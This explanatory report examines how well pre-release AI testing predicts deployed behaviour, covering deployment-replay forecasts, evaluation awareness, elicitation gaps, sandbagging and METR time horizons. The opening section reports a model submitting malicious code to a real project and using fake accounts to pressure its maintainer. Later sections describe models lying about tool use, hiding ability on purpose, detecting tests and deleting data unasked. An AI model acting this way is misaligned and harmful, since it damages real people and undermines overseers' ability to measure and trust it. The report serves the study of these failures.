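The belief was therefore partly an excuse, but it still affected the model's behaviour, since the model gave up the original plan when the excuse was no longer available. Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise supports this. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic cautions that its automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and that it doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in deployment, which is the number a linking assumption would need. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the safeguards switched off for the tests would be running.

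Anthropic had little warning from the tests before release. In June, it judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. But in the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, which did so in 39% of runs. The earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In Srivastava's terms, $\varepsilon$ was zero for that situation, so a larger sample from the same tests would not have revealed the difference.

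Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's own tests in July, for which the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

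Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a deployed agent may also mistake a real system for a test and do real damage. But testers can't assume that such behaviour will be as common in deployment as in simulations, because its frequency in deployment depends on how often the model mistakes real situations for simulated ones.

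Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved much better in these exercises. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may be part of the reason, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to observe the models in situations where nothing suggests a test.

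## How pre-release forecasts compared with observed rates

In deployment simulation, a developer with an earlier model in public use takes users' conversations with that model, replays them with an unreleased one, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. The developer uses the result to forecast the harm rate after release, then measures the real rate once the model is released and compares it with the forecast. OpenAI's researchers did this for several chatbot models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

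The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search those responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the AI grader that counts each kind, and record each rate as a forecast.
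5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecasts depend on the assumption that users will send the new model roughly the messages they sent the old one. This is much easier to defend than assuming that prompts written by testers resemble real use. But the forecasts cover only the kinds of conversation that the developer replays. OpenAI left out business accounts, outside software built on its models, its coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data. The new model also writes only one response per conversation, although the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

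The study used about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, eleven of which involved content that OpenAI forbids or treats as harmful, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

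GPT-5.4 was the main test. On 6 March 2026, before its release, the researchers registered their forecasts, the 20 categories, the outcome measurement period, and the statistical tests. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. This was the day before they first looked at the outcomes, but too late to inform the decision to release.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other predicts the rate in real use from a model's failure rate on OpenAI's existing test of hard prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It bases this prediction on how the two rates moved together in earlier releases, and it covers only nine categories.

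To score a forecast rate $p$ when the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real responses, they used

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big].$$

A lower score means that the forecast made the outcome less surprising. The tests compared average scores across categories.

The March forecasts, the only ones available before release, didn't significantly beat either simple method (p = 0.64 against assuming no change and 0.13 against hard prompts). The April forecasts significantly beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006), but not the assumption of no change (p = 0.20). The researchers then found an error in each set of comparison figures, and correcting these errors improved the scores of both simple methods. After the corrections, the simulation still beat the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but scored slightly worse on average than assuming no change. The researchers had already seen the outcomes, so they don't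 count the p = 0.047 result as confirmation.

One of the errors was in the previous rate for fabricated facts, which was entered as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average score than the no-change forecast. Because a single category changes the result, the comparison does not show that either method is generally better.

### How close the forecasts came

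OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) includes 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 40 of which the researchers produced retrospectively. The correlation between forecast and observed rates is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

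On the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, only slightly above the roughly 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one model to the next.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

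| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

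Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. A baseline that assumed no change was within a factor of two in 13 of the 20 cases, and its worst miss was a little over a factor of five.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. Over 100 million responses, the predicted rate amounts to 1,700 cases and the observed rate to 35,200, a factor of 21. The behaviour is fairly harmless, but an error of that size would be serious for a dangerous one.

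The case for simulation is stronger when a new model behaves very differently from the old one. For instance, simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, which no one could have inferred from the old rate. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the test had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Excluding extremism, simulation was correct in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. For changes of any size, the totals were 20 and 16 out of 27.

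The simulation also came closer to the observed rate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. The first result favours the simulation because a no-change forecast does badly on the categories that changed most. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories those will be.

Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new form of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from these releases. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, so the researchers conclude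 that no new kind of misbehaviour occurs in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations. That bound assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses a kind that appears ten or more times. The second assumption is hard to check for misbehaviour nobody has seen.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because users behave differently after the release, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ be the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4\to5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in real use. Then

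$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations, since the model and the replay software are the same for both rates. The second measures the effect of the replay software, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

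Most of the largest errors came from the replay software. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software that serves the public. This is encouraging for the method because developers can improve their own software, whereas they can't control what users do.

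Changes in traffic still matter. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so the variation didn't come only from users. The researchers still suggest replaying the most recent conversations rather than a sample from the old model's whole time in use. They also warn that although changing traffic had a small effect in this study, that may not hold for a model with substantially new abilities.

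### Whether the model can tell

The replay would be of little use if models recognised it as a test, so the researchers checked whether GPT-5.2 did. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested for alignment and for reasoning about how others would grade or monitor it.

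The classifier labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the mislabelled real conversations came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Explicit remarks about being tested appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about grading or monitoring appeared in 62% to 76% of those samples and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

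For ordinary chat, replay removes most of the visible difference between testing and use, though a model may still detect the difference without mentioning it.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A session in which an agent edits files or sends network requests is much harder to replay. The files and websites the agent used may have changed by the time of the test. If testers connect an unreleased model to live systems, it could cause the damage they are trying to predict.

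To address this, the researchers had a second AI model simulate the tools. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could see how the original session had gone, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, look up past responses from similar tools, and read network services without changing them. To check the simulations, another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

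The same model also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, and they used only sessions with complete code available. In later tests with newer models, the judge mistook simulated sessions for real ones about 42% of the time.

### What testers outside the company can do

Because outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

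Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the trial to five OpenAI models. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, with a correlation of 0.65. So an outsider can tell common failures from rare ones, but would have to report a wide range for any single rate. The forecasts were much worse for six categories involving tool use, such as lying about tool results. WildChat contains little tool use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages.

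Outsiders usually can't see a model's full chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding it matters more for some kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can't tell whether an answer conceals uncertainty without knowing how uncertain the model was.

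Public conversations also let testers compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults such as made-up facts, so the agreement is weak evidence about rarer and more serious behaviour.

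### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model family. It predicted that the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07% of responses, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. To check its replay software, the company had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. Several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise, so the software still needs work.

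The company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the software too much after making them. A forecast can be checked fairly only if the developer keeps its measurements comparable until it has the results.

One later forecast was roughly checked against real use. A simulation that replayed coding sessions from inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored internal use. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based only on an older model's traffic.

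OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for actions of this severity or worse. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's flag rate would be about 0.08%, not far above the measured 0.063%.

The main uncertainty is whether GPT-6 Astra's lower rate of serious flags reflects better behaviour. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the monitors rely on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to write incriminating things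 there, so some of the apparent improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitors missed. In November, OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

OpenAI ran all of these checks on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them without its private logs. Another developer with different users and software might get larger or smaller errors.

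### How narrow a forecast can be

A developer can usually forecast the rate of common misbehaviour in chat to within about a factor of two if the same grader measures it before and after release. This range applies only to the misbehaviour that the grader flags. If the grader misses half the cases both times, the forecast can still match the observed rate, but the true rate will be twice as high.

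An upper bound that holds 95% of the time has to be wider. If the error in the next forecast comes from the same process as the 20 errors for GPT-5.4, the chance that it will be a worse underestimate than all 20 is one in 21, or just under 5%. To get a 95% upper bound, the developer would multiply its forecast by the worst past underestimate, the factor of 21 for calculator hacking. A bound that holds about 90% of the time would need a multiplier of only 3.5, the second-worst underestimate. With a perfect replay, a multiplier of 2.5 would have been enough even for 95%, so improving the software could narrow the bound considerably. All of these multipliers may be too small for a new release, because errors in the same release share causes, so 20 categories provide less evidence than 20 independent forecasts would.

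Rare harms are out of reach for a different reason. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which would still allow 500 cases in 100 million. For a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, the chance of seeing it at all in a million replayed ones is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The replay would probably show no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. In the running example, that is 300 harmful conversations a month, when the true number is ten. The developer would have to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. Estimating its rate to within a factor of two would require about eight cases, which means replaying about 80 million conversations, most of a month's public use.

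The researchers suggest stratified sampling to find rarer failures with fewer replays. This would help only if the old conversations contain situations that trigger the failure, and they may not if the failure depends on a new ability.

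## Why tests rarely set an upper limit on capability

Replaying old conversations shows little about abilities that the old model lacked, so developers also test abilities directly. They give a new model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and record how often it succeeds. One success shows that at least one way of using the model works, but a failure shows only that the testers' approach didn't work, and someone else may find a better one.

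Testers still have to check successes, since a model may pass by exploiting a fault in the scoring or by recalling an answer from its training data. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, looks for both. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four public machine-learning tasks, so METR (2026) asked the company whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. Testers can often settle such doubts by examining the successful runs. Failed runs are less conclusive, even in a statistical test for an absent capability, because they don't show what the model would have done with other instructions or tools.

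Let $s(e)$ be the model's score on a task when someone uses elicitation method $e$, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, number of attempts and further training. Let $T$ be the set of methods that the testers tried and $U$ the set that users could apply. The elicitation gap is

$$\max_{e\in U}s(e)\;-\;\max_{e\in T}s(e).$$

A test measures only the testers' best score, $\max_{e\in T}s(e)$, where $T$ is the set of methods they tried and $s(e)$ is the model's score with method $e$. If the testers assume nothing about the methods they didn't try, a valid interval for the best score users could achieve must extend to a perfect score, no matter how often the model failed in testing. If $T$ includes every method in $U$, the set available to users, then users can't beat the testers' best score, and that score is an upper limit apart from sampling error.

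### Where the gap comes from

Precise instructions can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. METR estimated early in 2026 that Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that AI agents had already written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months. Those tasks came with extremely precise specifications, and Cotra thought that agents could already handle more than 100 hours of human work on tasks of that kind. This is a judgement about different tasks from the ones METR dealt with in its estimate, so the precision of the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

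Test results also depend on the model's tools. Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it), and fixes failures unrelated to ability. METR found that models could manage tasks 40 to 100 times longer in software than in visual computer use, where poor perception holds them back. A test that makes a model click through a graphical program may therefore be measuring how well it reads a screen, and a user who lets the same model work with text commands might get much further.

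METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved only four reliably but 14 at least some of the time. A user who can try several times and recognise a good result would therefore get far more from the model than its reliable successes suggest. The model may also be able to solve the five tasks it never solved in testing. METR typically makes eight attempts at a task, and eight failures only bound the chance of success on a single attempt at 31%. At that rate, 20 more attempts would almost certainly include a success.

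A model's attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, which limits how much retrying can raise its success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's data and found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If success had depended only on the task's length and independent luck on each attempt, the figure would have been about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could raise its success rate on these tasks from around half to around two-thirds.

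More computation per attempt can also raise a score. In December 2024, François Chollet reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. METR limits the amount of text a model can process in each run, then checks whether the limit was high enough.

Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the models' full ability without the password.

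Finally, some methods are invented only after the testing is done. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that people had applied to finished models, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers. It compared them by estimating how much computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For most techniques, this was more than five times as much as the developer had used, and for some it was more than 20 times. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so the 2023 figures may overstate what users can still gain.

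### An argument for an upper limit

Testers can still argue that a model is unable to do something dangerous. The best available argument has four premises:

1. The testers put in at least as much skill and effort as any user the claim covers.
2. Their methods brought out the capability in another model that they knew had it.
3. Training the model directly on the task left its score below the dangerous level.
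4. The score stays below that level after the testers add a margin for techniques that may appear later.

Together, these would support an upper limit for a stated group of users over a stated period. None of them is easy to establish.

Testers have difficulty matching users' effort because there are so many users. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a full evaluation as about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks of work. If one skilled user in 10,000 would think of a much better method of using the model, a team of 20 equally skilled testers would have a 0.2% chance of including such a person. A million skilled users would include about 100, and any of them could publish the method.

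Testers who work with the developer may be able to use a version without safety training, train the model further, or read its internal state. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, most users can do none of this, so a claimed upper limit on what individual users with modest budgets can do with the model may be credible. Such a limit is much harder to defend for a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are public, because anyone with enough computing power can train the model further, including governments that can outspend any test team.

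Researchers can check elicitation methods on a model known to have the capability, just as they can test a red team on reference models known to be dangerous. Password-locked models suit this because the researchers hid the ability themselves and so know it is there. But an ability suppressed with brief training may be easier to recover than one that a model acquired in some other way and never shows. Training also recovered abilities less dependably when Greenblatt and colleagues had no demonstrations to train on and could only score the model's answers. This is a concern for any task beyond human ability, because nobody can write the demonstrations.

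Direct training is probably the strongest part of the argument. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before publishing the model's weights. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. If the training taught gpt-oss something new instead of revealing an ability it already had, the estimate would be too high, which is the safer direction for an upper limit.

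However, training needs a task that someone can score, and no one can let a model practise a real catastrophe. The developer has to use substitutes and assume they are no harder than the real task. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so if a model fails every time, the training may have nothing to strengthen, even if a better starting prompt would have produced a success. Outsiders may also have better data than the developer used, or spend more on training.

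The most speculative part of an upper limit is the margin for techniques developed after testing. One way to estimate it is from the historical trend in time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. METR found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every six or seven months over the long run, or grown by a factor of 3.3 to 4 each year. Much of that growth came from new models, so a fourfold margin looks generous for a year of better techniques applied to one fixed model. It still isn't guaranteed to be enough, and the limit applies only for that year.

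Tests can rule out dangerous capability most convincingly in models far below the dangerous level. GPT-2, from 2019, could do software tasks that take people about two seconds (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Even if testers had underestimated it a hundredfold, its limit would have been tasks that take people under four minutes. The same error for Opus 4.6 would raise the limit from 12 hours to 1,200, or 30 working weeks. For a model that strong, testers need a much better estimate of the elicitation gap, which is how far test results fall short of what the model can do.

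### Models that hold back

A test can also fail to set an upper limit if the model performs below its ability. In a progress report, METR (2026) warned that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and described work on automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

Detecting this sandbagging has proved difficult. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising but less thoroughly tested.

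Further training consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It produced false alarms when used to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved honest models too. False alarms matter less to testers who want an upper limit, since they can use the score after training whether or not the model was holding back. That would be a good reason to make training a standard part of such tests. However, researchers had created the underperformance in these experiments, so training may work less well on a model that learned to sandbag by itself.

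### How METR estimates a time horizon

Even if the model tries its best and the testers' methods are good enough, the estimated range for its capability can be very wide, as METR's time horizons show.

METR's collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using a geometric mean to limit the influence of a few very slow attempts. METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

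Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success on a task of human length $t$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

and chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that fit the results best, with less weight on each task that has many close relatives in the collection. At $t=h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human time, not how long the AI works, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

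METR uses a bootstrap to get a range. It randomly samples groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the curve to get a new horizon. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

The table shows METR's results for three Anthropic models.

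| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6 |

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, wrote in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Later that month, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the ranges for existing models, but the range for Opus 4.6, released in February, was as wide as the range for Opus 4.5 had been before the expansion.

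METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6, but the top of its range is lower, at 55 hours compared with 66. Both figures come from extending a fitted curve well past the longest tasks in the collection, which take 30 hours, so the difference between them is not evidence of a difference in what the models could do at their best.

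### Why the upper end stretches

The formula for the curve shows why a few results have so much influence. If a model solves a share $p$ of tasks of length $t$, and the slope is already fixed, its horizon is

$$h=t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 imply that $\beta$ is about 0.6. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection are ten that take 16 hours each. If the model solves five of them, the formula gives a horizon of 16 hours. Solving six gives 31 hours, seven gives 66 and eight gives about 160. If the model solves all ten, the formula gives no finite horizon.

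When a model solves many of the hardest tasks available, it fails too few tasks to rule out high estimates of its horizon. Longer tasks would rule them out. A model with a 16-hour horizon would fail most 160-hour tasks, and those failures would show that its horizon was shorter than 160 hours. The lower end of the estimate is better supported, because the tests include many shorter tasks that a weaker model would have failed more often.

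METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours. The estimate was 14.5 hours at the time. METR later corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had modestly inflated the estimates for recent models.

Failures on very easy tasks also distort the result. Even a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, because a steeper curve would assign them almost no probability. METR recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this record is strictly better.

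METR tried other reasonable curves, some of which lowered the estimate by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered it from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Errors in the human times probably inflate the estimate too, because the longest tasks in a collection are the most likely to have overestimated times. A rough correction for this lowered it to 7 h 38 min, or 5 h 20 min without the public tasks. Most of these choices put the horizon below 12 hours, and all the results stay within the published range. They support a lower best guess, but they don't provide the failures on longer tasks that would establish an upper limit.

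Even an exact 50% horizon wouldn't be an upper limit on capability. METR's fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1 h 10 min, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the model's chance of success would be 20% at about ten times the 50% horizon, or around 120 hours, though there are no tasks of that length to check this against. A 20% chance might be enough for someone who needs a dangerous project to succeed only once.

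### What a reanalysis changed

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In the simpler of their two approaches, model $j$ has ability $\alpha_j$, and its chance of success $p_j(t)$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t).$$

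The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for an AI. $f$ is a straight line in METR's curve, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend but require that longer tasks never become easier. In their fuller approach, they also give each task its own difficulty and account for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts.

One analysis found that a task's difficulty for an AI model hardly changes as the time a person needs for it rises from two minutes to 30, and that the relationship is close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for the model than one that takes five. Progress from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

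The researchers tested their curves by fitting them to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on others. Both approaches did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% ranges. Those ranges depend on the assumed type of curve, because METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and attempts but always fits the same type.

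The estimates for the strongest models barely changed, which is reassuring for the range of task lengths covered. But Nguyen and Fithian stress that $f$ could become flat or steep beyond that range. If it flattened after 30 hours, a model that could do 30-hour tasks might succeed at 300-hour tasks almost as often.

Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to rise less steeply as projects get longer. It is hard to divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into smaller pieces. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, they might make progress on projects of any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since planning the division could itself take months. But a credible upper limit would have to allow for this possibility, and METR's current tasks can't test it.

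### What the ranges leave out

METR's bootstrap treats the times people took on the tasks as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the ranges for the time horizons by 14%. Systematic errors would matter far more. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. If they were too short, the top of the range for Opus 4.6 would rise from 66 hours to about 150.

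METR also ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's rough correction for errors in human times lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by about a third. Because plausible corrections change the estimate in opposite directions, the true horizon could be higher or lower than the published one. The rate of progress is much more certain, since the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

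Each bootstrap sample reuses runs that METR made with a particular scaffold and budget, so the ranges can't reflect the elicitation gap, which is how much more the model would have achieved with a better method. They also don't allow for sandbagging that METR's monitors missed.

The ranges also apply only to self-contained tasks that a program can score, like METR's. Companies train their models extensively on automatically scored tasks, so METR expects such tests to overstate performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projected horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projections used a general index of AI capability to extend METR's measurements to newer models. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

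This is good evidence that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't carry over to everyday research. It is weaker evidence of safety, because some dangerous tasks may resemble METR's more than they resemble office work. Breaking into a computer system, for instance, can have a clear goal and give quick feedback.

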